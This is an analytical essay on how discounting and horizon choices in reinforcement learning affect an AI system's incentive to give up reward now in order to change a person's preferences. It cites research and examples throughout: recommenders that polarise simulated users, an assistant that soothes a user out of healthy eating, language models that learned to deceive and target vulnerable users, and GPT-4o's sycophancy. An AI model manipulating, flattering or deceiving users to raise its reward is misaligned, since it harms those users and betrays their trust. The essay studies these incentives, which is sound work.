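# How Exponential, Hyperbolic, Average-Reward and Finite-Horizon Criteria Value Changing a Person's Preferences

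## The choice: less reward now for a person who wants something different later

Preference shaping means acting to change what a person wants, whether or not the change is welcome. Teachers and advertisers do it, and so can a recommender system, a chatbot or any other AI system that interacts with the same person repeatedly. A system that earns reward from a person's responses can give up some reward now by offering things the person does not yet like, then earn more later once the person has come to like them.

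Whether it is worth giving up reward now to change a person's preferences depends on how the system's objective weighs earlier reward against later reward. A criterion is a rule that ranks possible courses of action by the rewards they produce over time. Exponential discounting shrinks the weight of reward by a constant ratio with each step into the future. Hyperbolic discounting shrinks it quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A finite-horizon criterion counts reward only over a limited number of steps, and an average-reward criterion counts only the long-run reward per step.

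*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant whose training rewards the future satisfaction of its user, Alice. Alice has health problems and has asked for help with eating better. During training, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat well, so it soothes them. Alice ends up really content with her fast food, though she might well have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

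### Reward functions that change

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number, the reward, to every step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and solving the process means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward. In this model, the system's actions can change the state of the world but not the reward function.

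Carroll and colleagues drop that restriction. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and its transition function governs how both the person's cognitive state and the state of the world change. An action can therefore change both the world and how the person evaluates it. A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and passing appetites as well as preferences in the strict sense, because the methods that learn reward functions from human feedback pick up all of these together. "Preferences" is shorthand for all of them.

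People's preferences also change without a system acting on them, so we need a baseline to define influence. The baseline here is a policy of doing nothing. A system influences a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have under that policy.

In the paper's main example, the system can at each step show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's scores depend on his state.

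| | Bob with his natural preferences | Bob once influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob the material makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or keeps him one if he already is. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The system must therefore keep showing him the material to keep him a conspiracy theorist, which also gives the influenced Bob exactly what he wants.

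If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, influence earns −100 over one step and inaction earns 10. Over two steps, influence earns −100 and then 100, for a total of 0, while inaction earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction earns 30, and the lead grows by 90 with each further step. So when the horizon, the number of steps that count, is longer than two, the best policy is to influence Bob at every step, although he strongly opposes it at the start.

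The sacrifice, c, is the reward the system gives up, relative to not shaping, to bring the change about. For Bob it is 110, the drop from 10 to −100. The gain, g, is the extra reward per step once the preferences have changed, starting one step after the sacrifice. For Bob it is 90, so two later steps are needed to make up for the sacrifice, which explains the threshold. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a fairly broad class of cases, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal.

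### A closer bargain

Bob's case is lopsided. The gain is so large beside the sacrifice that almost any criterion with a serious weight on the future will favour influence, and the case tells us little about how criteria differ. A less generous exchange is more useful. Suppose that doing nothing earns 10 per step, that one shaping step earns 0, and that every later step earns 11. The two streams are:

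- do nothing: 10, 10, 10, 10, …
- shape at once: 0, 11, 11, 11, …

Here c = 10 and g = 1. Unlike Bob's, these changed preferences last without further effort, so the gain continues for as long as the reward stream does. The undiscounted totals are equal after eleven steps, at 110 each, and shaping has the higher total from the twelfth step on.

Most criteria do not use plain totals. A discount function d(t) gives the weight that reward t steps away has now, with d(0) = 1 for the present step. Shaping at once costs c at full weight and brings in g at every later step, each at its own weight. It pays when c is smaller than

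g × [d(1) + d(2) + d(3) + …].

This quantity is the break-even sacrifice, the largest c acceptable under a criterion for a given g. When g = 1, it equals the sum of the weights on all future steps, so shaping at once is worth a sacrifice of 10 only if that sum exceeds 10.

As an artificial example of the definition, suppose the stream lasts sixteen steps and the criterion gives weight 1 to the present step and ½ to each later step. At the first step there are fifteen later steps, so the break-even sacrifice is 15 × ½ = 7.5. Shaping at once requires a sacrifice of 10, so it is not worthwhile under this criterion.

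But the system can also plan to wait one step and then shape the person's preferences. Both the sacrifice and the gain are then in the future, where rewards have weight ½. The sacrifice counts as 5 and the gain over the following fourteen steps counts as 7, so the plan is better than never shaping. It is also better than waiting any longer, so the system waits one step. When the second step arrives, it is the present and has weight 1. The sacrifice counts as 10 again while the gain still counts as 7, so shaping is no longer worthwhile.

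A criterion is time-consistent if a plan that is best now is still best when its later steps arrive, but this criterion is not. The example also shows that, without time-consistency, knowing how much immediate reward a system would give up to change a person's preferences may not be enough to predict its behaviour. The prediction also depends on when the system would act and whether it would carry out its plan.

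### Whose preferences keep the score

All these sums assume that the person scores each step by the preferences they have at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The 11 in the second stream, for example, is the score the person gives after the change, on the changed scale. A break-even sacrifice calculated from c and g, as above, depends on the same assumption.

There are practical reasons for the assumption. A recommender system collects clicks from users as they are when they click, so a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks is in effect maximising real-time reward. Real-time reward also keeps the mathematics simple, because one can include the person's current preferences in the state of an ordinary Markov decision process and apply the usual theory of discounting unchanged. Including preferences in the state only expresses the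 choice of real-time reward in another notation, so it does not show that real-time reward is the right thing to maximise.

The obvious alternative is to score every step by the person's initial preferences. For Bob this reverses the result. His natural preferences assign −100 to each influencing step, whatever he has come to think in the meantime. Each later step of influence, which was 90 better than leaving him alone, is now 110 worse. Over three steps, influence earns −300, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. No weighting of the steps over time can make influence the better choice, because it is worse at every step. The same would be true of the closer bargain if the original preferences gave the later steps anything below 10.

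A system that scores by a person's initial preferences protects whatever preferences happen to come first. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, the best policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he drifts away from those beliefs on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would dislike the life. Under his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and hold him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his later preferences.

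Carroll and colleagues object to real-time reward because it adds up the scores of different selves. It combines natural Bob's −100 and influenced Bob's 100 into one total, as if both had scored on the same scale. They accept adding rewards over time, as all eight of the objectives they compare do, but they do not commit to the assumption that different selves share a scale.

In a second example, a person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence in one state, and 25 to inaction and 20 to influence in the other. The person prefers inaction by the same margin in both states. Yet the policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last, only because the person scores both actions higher in the second state.

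Some philosophers of wellbeing accept this result. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) defends diagonalism, the principle that how good a period of your life is for you depends on how you feel about that period during it. Suppose that during the earlier of two periods, you rate the earlier one at −2 and the later one at −4. During the later period, you rate the earlier one at 4 and the later one at 2. You prefer the earlier period at both times, but Bykvist holds that the later one is better for you because you disliked the earlier period while living through it and liked the later one while living through it.

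The same thought tells against scoring by initial preferences. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, takes up choices that will shape the chooser's own preferences, such as whether to marry, and concludes that the attitude you would have taken to a life from outside it, without ever living it, does not count. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues for the same conclusion at greater length. Applied to Bob, it means that the distaste of a Bob who never became a conspiracy theorist is no evidence that the conspiracy theorist's life is bad for him. (Natural Bob does live through the first step of that life, and real-time reward counts his −100 for it in full.)

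The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* treats a person's past, present and future selves as a collective on whose behalf the present self decides. The present self therefore owes them some aggregation of their values. This supports adding across selves, though not quite real-time reward, because each self's values apply to the whole outcome and not only to the period in which that self exists.

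This defence does not go as far as a maximiser of real-time reward would need. Bykvist concedes in the 2007 paper that comparing the strength of attitudes across different possible selves is a controversial assumption. Diagonalism is also a principle about periods, and Bykvist rejects as implausible the view that momentary scores settle how well a whole life goes, because people want things to happen in a certain order and want their projects finished, even if they can no longer enjoy the result. A sum of real-time rewards leaves out these wishes.

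Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against diagonalism by distinguishing two kinds of dislike that an earlier self might have for a later period. The dislike might be counterfactual, meaning that the earlier self would hate the later period if it were happening now. In that case the earlier self doesn't really disagree with the later one and can happily defer to it. Or the dislike might be a real concern, held now, about what happens later, and then Moreno sees no reason to ignore it when judging how well the earlier self is doing. Bob's dislike looks like the second kind, which makes his objection hard to discount. By the terms of the example, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

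So real-time reward is a fair description of what many systems earn, which is all we need to calculate how much reward a system would give up. Whether it also describes what is good for the people the systems earn it from is disputed.

### A price is not a verdict

Suppose the system is a personal trainer for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. The trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, Diana gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once energised, she gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone. Carroll and colleagues gave this case the same numbers as Bob's, so the sacrifice is again 110, the gain is again 90, and nudging scores higher above the same horizon. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only these numbers cannot distinguish the two cases.

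Carroll and colleagues also consider a more cautious formula, which allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. This protects Bob, but it also rules out the trainer, because Diana objects when she is tired.

Only something outside the reward stream can distinguish the cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) focuses on the mechanism behind a change, and gives later preferences more standing if they are well formed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) focuses on the size and speed of the change. It treats preference change as natural, and proposes one cap on the total shift a system may cause over a given period and another on the shift in any single step. The concern is large or rapid change that the system drives, especially when the person ends up worse off.

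Neither c nor g reflects any of this. A patient may want to skip the first sessions of therapy and be glad of them by the end, and a campaign of manipulation can produce exactly the same scores over time. Under any given criterion, the two then have the same break-even sacrifice.

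## Exponential discounting: a finite price, and the same answer at every date

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by the discount function d(t) = γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a constant with 0 ≤ γ < 1. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away.

The break-even sacrifice depends on the sum of the weights on all future steps, S = γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Multiplying S by γ gives γ² + γ³ + …, which is S without its first term. So S − γS = γ, and therefore S = γ/(1 − γ). The break-even sacrifice is

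gγ/(1 − γ).

This is finite for every γ below 1, even though the gain never stops. Some sacrifices are therefore too large to be worth making, however long the changed preferences last.

We can also hold c and g fixed and ask how high γ has to be. Shaping pays when c < gγ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γ turns this into

γ > c/(c + g).

For Bob, with c = 110 and g = 90, the threshold is 0.55. A system that discounted reward by 40% at every step, a discount factor of 0.6, would still turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In the closer case, where c = 10 and g = 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909.

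| γ | Break-even sacrifice when g = 1 | Value of doing nothing | Value of shaping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 200 | 209 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1,000 | 1,089 |

Small changes in γ matter far more near 1 than elsewhere. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.51 barely moves the break-even sacrifice, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves it from 49 to 99. The reason is that γ/(1 − γ) equals 1/(1 − γ) − 1, so what counts is the distance between γ and 1, and halving that distance roughly doubles the price. Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 look like nearly the same setting, yet the second justifies a sacrifice ten times as large. (These figures assume that the person stays and the new preferences last. A chance of departure works like a lower γ, and fading preferences shrink the gain.)

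### Now or never

An exponential discounter facing the closer bargain never plans to shape later. To see why, compare shaping at some step τ with shaping at step τ + 1. The two plans earn the same at every other step. At step τ the earlier plan is behind by c, because it makes the sacrifice then. At step τ + 1 it is ahead by g + c, because it already brings in the gain while the later plan is making the sacrifice. With the weights included, the earlier plan's advantage is

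−cγ^τ + (g + c)γ^(τ+1) = γ^τ × (gγ − c(1 − γ)).

For any γ above 0, the factor γ^τ is positive, so the sign depends only on the bracket, which does not contain τ. If γ is above the threshold, the bracket is positive, every delay makes things worse, and the best plan is to shape at once.

If γ is below the threshold, each delay shrinks the loss from shaping towards zero but never turns it into a gain, so the best plan is never to shape. With γ = 0.9, shaping now is worth 1 less than never shaping, shaping one step later is worth 0.9 less, and shaping two steps later is worth 0.81 less. At the threshold, all dates are equally good.

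The answer also stays the same as time passes. When step τ arrives, it becomes the present, with weight 1, and the weight of every later step has grown by the same factor, 1/γ^τ. Multiplying all the weights by one number doesn't change how plans rank. Exponential discounting is therefore time-consistent, and under it the break-even sacrifice is enough to predict what the system will do.

The now-or-never result depends on c and g staying constant. Suppose the person will be easier to persuade at the next step, so that c falls from 10 to 5. With γ = 0.95, shaping now is worth 19 − 10 = 9, and shaping one step later is worth 0.95 × (19 − 5) = 13.3, so the system does best to wait. When the next step comes, shaping is still the best choice, and the system goes ahead.

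### A discount factor of zero

A system with γ = 0 is myopic: only present reward has any weight. Its break-even sacrifice is zero, whatever the gain.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learning algorithms with γ = 0 ever give up immediate reward for later reward. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 at the next step, which is worthwhile for any γ above ½. With γ = 0, REINFORCE, which makes rewarded actions more likely, almost never cooperated. But Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

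The agent seldom changed its action, so it mostly saw cooperation followed by cooperation, which earns 0, and defection followed by defection, which earns −½. As a result, it underestimated the immediate advantage of defecting. Setting γ to zero removes the justification for a sacrifice, but a learning algorithm can still make one by mistake.

Setting γ = 0 also doesn't prevent influence that brings an immediate gain. Suppose an action yields 10 more than inaction now and 1 less at every later step, because of its effect on the person. This is the closer bargain with the signs reversed, so it is worthwhile at every γ below 10/11, including zero. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. Raising γ above 10/11 would remove the incentive for this kind of influence but create one for the kind that starts with a loss.

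Language models raise the same problem. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that training on short-term preference signals reinforces agreement and validation in the moment, even when this leaves the user worse off later.

The γ in a language model's training code applies between the tokens, or word fragments, of a response, rather than between exchanges with the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that implementations usually set this γ to 1, to treat the whole response as one action. Training episodes often end with that response. If a step is one exchange with the person, such training gives later steps no weight, which amounts to γ = 0.

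### Recommenders trained on simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained two recommender systems with the same algorithm on the same simulated users, whose preferences could change. One recommender had a discount factor of γ = 0 and the other had γ = 0.99.

In their simulation, a user's preferences and each item of content are directions on a circle. An item is more engaging the closer its direction is to the user's. Users tend to choose engaging items, and they expect future recommendations to resemble the most common items in the current batch. Their preferences then drift towards ones that such recommendations would satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. Users choose less randomly when their preferences lie in either of two regions of the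 circle. This makes them more rewarding to serve, and one region is more rewarding than the other.

The researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways.

| Total engagement, scored by | γ = 0 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| the preferences users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| the preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

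The recommender with γ = 0.99 scored higher on real-time reward but worse on both other standards. It moved users' preferences away from where they began and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less.

The results depended on the recommender's reward as well as its discount factor. When the researchers also rewarded the long-horizon recommender for doing well by the two other standards, its real-time engagement fell to 5.28, and its score by users' initial preferences rose to 6.21. They also acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The comparison therefore shows that a higher γ can produce larger shifts, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

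Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, model a simpler user, described by the probabilities of clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. In this model, after seeing an article from the opposing side, left- and right-wing users become, on average, more likely to click on articles from their own side. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click over 30 recommendations, with γ = 0.999.

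One of the five users starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.1 chance of clicking on each other kind. Showing this user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks at that step but raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing article, up to a maximum of 0.75. The recommender learned to do this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, and the rest showing them left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of article. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise a centrist.

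This is a clear case of a system sacrificing reward to change preferences, but it does not isolate the effect of γ. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not vary the discount factor, and they give no number for how far preferences moved. The short session also limited the break-even sacrifice more than γ did. With 29 recommendations left after the first, that sacrifice was at most about 29 times the gain per step, whereas γ = 0.999 in an endless stream would allow 999 times.

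Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a baseline that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source. It earned similar reward, which they take as a sign that tampering was not necessary for good results. But the baseline was not free of tampering, because about a third of its random recommendations would have come from the opposing side and must have polarised some users by accident.

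At the other end of the range, Pantea's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used only γ = 0.5. It tested two forms of Q-learning that recommend short lists of items. One, SlateQ, estimates a separate value for each item on the list. The simulated users had an interest in each of 20 topics. After a user consumed an item, some interests could rise or fall, and stronger interests were more likely to rise. Higher-quality items used up the user's time more slowly, so a recommender could gain in the long run by steering users towards them.

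The recommenders instead matched items to users' current interests, and the average quality of their recommendations stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, hardly better than random. Pantea describes this behaviour as myopic. We would expect it from the formula, since at γ = 0.5 the break-even sacrifice is only one step's gain. But Pantea left other values of γ to future work, so we cannot tell whether the discount factor was responsible. The thesis measures engagement, quality and satisfaction, but does not report how far the recommenders moved users' interests.

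In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. These results concern the source of the reward, not how much weight later reward receives.

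*MONA* (2025) studies systems that exploit flaws in their reward over several steps. In one of its experiments, training with a longer horizon found the exploit more often and also tended to improve performance. Recommender research still pursues long-term reward. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a recommender trained on the discounted reward of a whole session had a higher estimated return than those trained to predict users' next or positive interactions.

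### From simulated users to real ones

In each of the recommender simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how a recommendation changes a user. That rule largely determines how much reward the recommender gives up to shape the user and how much it gains by doing so. The simulations can show whether a learning algorithm finds a worthwhile sacrifice that the researchers have made available, but they do not measure c and g for real people, so we cannot use them to determine which discount factors would be high enough in practice.

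Researchers could make simulated users more realistic by calibrating them with data from *HorizonBench* (2026) on how 160 people's preferences changed over 13 weeks around planned life events. But these data are more useful for studying how preferences develop without a system's influence than for estimating what a system would have to give up to change them.

Real preferences may also move much more slowly than simulated ones. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues cite evidence that people's readiness to click changes over months in response to the quality and number of advertisements. They estimate that a recommender's influence on a user's underlying state can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

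When change is this slow, the required γ is considerably higher. Suppose a change takes n steps, and the agent loses c at each of them and gains g at every step afterwards. The discounted losses total c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) and the discounted gains total gγ^n/(1 − γ), so shaping is worthwhile when γ^n > c/(c + g). This is the earlier condition with γ^n in place of γ. If c = 10, g = 1 and n = 10,000, then γ must be above about 0.99999. A discount factor of 0.99 is high enough for a one-step change but far too low for this one.

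A high enough γ does not guarantee that a system will learn to make the sacrifice. In a simulation by Mladenov and colleagues, a recommender chooses between "chocolate", which is immediately engaging but slowly lowers the user's satisfaction, and "kale", which is less engaging at first but slowly raises it. When the estimates of satisfaction were noisy, the learned values of the two options were almost indistinguishable over much of the range, and the resulting policies were poor. At γ = 0.99, making the recommender repeat each choice several times nearly doubled its performance, because the small differences between the options had time to add up.

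## Finite horizons: a fixed end date and a moving window

A finite-horizon criterion gives every step full weight up to a limit and no weight after it, whereas exponential weights shrink but never reach zero. With a fixed end date, the system counts reward up to a particular step, so fewer steps remain as time passes. With a moving window, it always counts the present step and the next H − 1 steps.

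In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues call these episode length and planning depth. If the two are equal, they give the same answer at the first step, but their answers can differ after that.

### A price that falls to zero

Suppose a fixed end is n steps away, counting the present step. Shaping now costs c and brings in g at each of the n − 1 steps that follow, all at full weight, so the break-even sacrifice is

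g(n − 1).

In the closer case, where c = 10 and g = 1, shaping is worthwhile if at least 12 steps are left. In a 30-step episode, this is true up to step 19.

| Step | Steps left | Break-even sacrifice | Result of shaping now, relative to never shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 29 | +19 |
| 10 | 21 | 20 | +10 |
| 19 | 12 | 11 | +1 |
| 20 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | −10 |

Each step of delay loses one step of gain, so the best plan is to shape the user's preferences at step 1. The later rows matter when the system's first chance to do so comes late. If a user first appears at step 25, the system will not shape that user's preferences.

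With a fixed end date, the value placed on changing a person's preferences varies over time, but the plan stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call this criterion a fixed lifetime and show that it is time-consistent, because the weights on the remaining steps don't change as time passes. The drawback is that someone has to know the end date in advance.

### A price that never falls

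A moving window always contains H steps, so the break-even sacrifice is always g(H − 1). A system with a 12-step window accepts the closer bargain at the first step and would accept it from a new user at the thousandth.

A window of H steps has the same break-even sacrifice as a discount factor of 1 − 1/H. For example, a window of 100 steps and a γ of 0.99 both justify a sacrifice of up to 99 times the gain. But unlike an exponential discounter, a system with a moving window may not keep to its plans.

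In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is, which earns 1 per step, or go, which earns more once and nothing after that. With a fixed end date, the best plan is to stay until the last step and then go. With a moving window of two or more steps, the agent also plans to go at the last step in the window. But the window moves forward with each step, so the planned step is no longer the last one when the agent reaches it, and the agent stays forever.

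This broken plan does no harm, because staying earns more in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the same fault does harm. An agent with a two-step window can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step the agent sees a larger reward one step ahead and waits for it, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4, because after that the reward grows too slowly to make up for the discounting.

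Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which amounts to a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in practice, presumably because most strategic games don't offer rewards that keep growing.

Each step of delay pushes one step of gain out of the window, so if shaping the person's preferences is worthwhile, the system does it at once. With g constant, it would wait only while c was falling by more than g per step.

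### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

With either a fixed end date or a moving window, the value placed on changing a person's preferences rises with the length of the horizon. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions under which some horizon is always long enough to make influence optimal.

The theorem covers deterministic processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the person has one of two reward functions, natural or influenced. Only a particular action, taken in a state that the system can reach, changes the person's reward function, and the change is irreversible. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher average reward (long-run reward per step) than any policy that never makes the change. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

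This is because reaching the right state and making the change takes a fixed number of steps, so it can lose only a fixed amount of reward. After the change, the influencing policy gains on the others by some positive amount per step on average, which more than makes up the loss if the horizon is long enough. The proof compares the influencing policy with a finite set of alternatives, so there is a single horizon long enough for it to beat all of them.

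The closer bargain meets these conditions, since the person's scores average 11 after the change and 10 without it. The conditions do not depend on the size of the sacrifice, so raising c from 10 to 1,000 only moves the threshold from 12 steps to 1,002. This makes the theorem general but limits its practical use, because few users may stay for the required horizon.

The theorem does not cover Bob's case because his change is reversible, yet influencing him still yields a higher return if the horizon is long enough. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

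### Influence that pays only in the middle

The formula g(n − 1) applies when the gain stays the same. Carroll and colleagues also work through a case in which the gain wears off.

Inaction earns 1 at every step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps. The person's preferences have then changed, and further influence earns 9, then 8, then 7, and eventually less than zero. The system must repeat its first action until the end.

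| Horizon | Total from inaction | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the system has no time to change the person's preferences. With two steps it can, but it loses by doing so. Influence is optimal for horizons of six to fifteen steps. For horizons above two, the total from influence is −½H² + 11½H − 41, and the total from inaction is H. The total from influence rises above the total from inaction between five and six steps and drops below it again between fifteen and sixteen.

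Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten therefore creates an incentive to influence this person, and lengthening it further to twenty removes that incentive.

The long horizon removes the incentive to influence the person only because the system cannot stop once it has started. Suppose one step of inaction, which the influenced person scores at −10, would restore the natural preferences. The system could then influence the person for eleven steps, for a total of 25, accept the −10, and earn 1 at every step afterwards. Its total would be 3 higher than under inaction at every horizon longer than eleven steps. So even when the gain wears off, a long horizon may not remove the incentive if the system can collect the early gains and then undo the change.

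In another of their examples, the optimal choice keeps changing as the horizon grows. Influence earns 1 at every step, while inaction earns slightly more than 0 at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore optimal at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. Theorem 1 does not apply, because both average 1 per step. Carroll and colleagues consider such cases contrived and expect that, for most real influence, the optimal choice will change at most three times as the horizon grows.

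### Clickbait and the single-session rating

Clickbait earns a click now with a misleading headline, but the disappointed user trusts later recommendations less. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system with a one-step horizon serves clickbait whenever the user still trusts it, because its objective doesn't count the later loss.

The reversed bargain from the discussion of γ = 0 earns 10 now and loses 1 at every later step, so its total value depends on the horizon. If the system must take the bargain now or never, the total is positive with ten steps or fewer, zero with eleven and negative with twelve or more.

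But suppose the clickbait works only once and the system can choose when to use it. With a fixed end, the best time is the last step, when none of the later losses count. With a moving window of two or more steps, using it at the window's last step always looks better than using it now, so the system keeps waiting and never uses it. Carroll and colleagues' model gives the same two results. The inconsistency that made Lattimore and Hutter's agent lose its whole reward protects the user here.

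YouTube once had a reward with this fault. It had designed its search and suggestion features to drive views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that in 2012 the company changed these features to favour videos that people watched over those they clicked on and abandoned. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube also explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could let a recommender learn how to make its users addicted, which takes many steps. Whether real recommenders learn such strategies is still an open question.

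Rating chatbots within a single session can create the same problem. *Position* gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. A reply that the other person is probably just busy is comforting and may well be reasonable. Repeated over weeks, such replies can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation, but ratings of single replies will not reflect that delay.

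As a remedy, the paper proposes lengthening the horizon through an optional mode that developers would train and test on later outcomes, such as whether users feel less regret. The signals easiest to collect would score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, and the hardest would compare whole conversations by how things turned out. One objection is that following up with people is unreliable and threatens their privacy. The paper acknowledges the difficulty but argues that developers already train on substitutes such as engagement, which nobody audits and which can also shape people's lives in the long run.

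OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later post, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the horizon alone.

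A longer horizon also helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. A user who sees through flattery will start to give it low ratings. Alice ends up content with her fast food and never rates her assistant low, so the reward won't show that the assistant has harmed her, however long the horizon is.

### What a shorter horizon can and cannot prevent

Shortening the horizon prevents influence that loses more reward at first than it gains back before the horizon ends. It can also keep a system from discovering slow methods of influence. If changing someone's preferences takes at least twenty steps, a system trained in ten-step episodes never completes the change within an episode.

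Like setting γ to 0, it does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, and it does not undo influence that has already happened. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, even a system with a horizon of one step will keep him as he is.

A short moving window can also allow a large change in small stages. A three-step window rules out a ten-step campaign that is rewarded only at the end. But it allows ten small changes if each brings a net gain within three steps, and these may leave the person with the same preferences as the campaign would have.

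Krueger and colleagues' case for myopic systems and YouTube's interest in longer horizons therefore address different kinds of influence. A designer worried about both needs a horizon short enough that shaping at a sacrifice isn't worthwhile and long enough that clickbait isn't either, and such a horizon may not exist. Suppose a system faces the closer bargain, which is worthwhile at horizons of twelve steps or more, and also has a chance, available only now, to use clickbait that loses 1 at every later step. If the clickbait gains 5 now, neither option is worthwhile at horizons of six to eleven steps. If it gains 20, it is worthwhile at every horizon up to twenty steps, so at least one of the two options is worthwhile at any horizon.

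Shortening the horizon also rules out sacrifices that users would welcome. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question gives a less satisfying reply now to give a better one later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to do this with a moving window. It simulated up to three further turns after each response, with another model playing the user, and scored the resulting conversation.

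On document editing, coding and mathematics, Wu and colleagues' models beat the best baselines by an average of 18.5% on measures of task success. Longer windows generally worked better than shorter ones, and all worked better than scoring only the immediate response. In a trial with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. They limited the window to save computation, not to limit influence. Finding out what a person wants is different from changing it, but a longer horizon makes a system more likely to give up immediate reward to do either.

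### Language models: full weight until the episode ends

Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which would make the break-even sacrifice infinite in an endless stream of rewards. In training, the total reward stays finite because the episode ends with the response and the reward usually comes once, at that point, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

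A lower γ would mainly teach the model to write shorter responses, because the reward for a response of T tokens would be multiplied by γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.99, a 500-token response would keep less than 1% of its reward. Yang and colleagues suggest lowering γ as a little-explored way to control length.

So γ = 1 is a fixed-end criterion here, with full weight up to the last token and none afterwards. Counted in exchanges with the person, n = 1, so the break-even sacrifice is zero. Carroll and colleagues point out that when a model trained this way holds a long conversation, it acts like a system with a moving window of one exchange.

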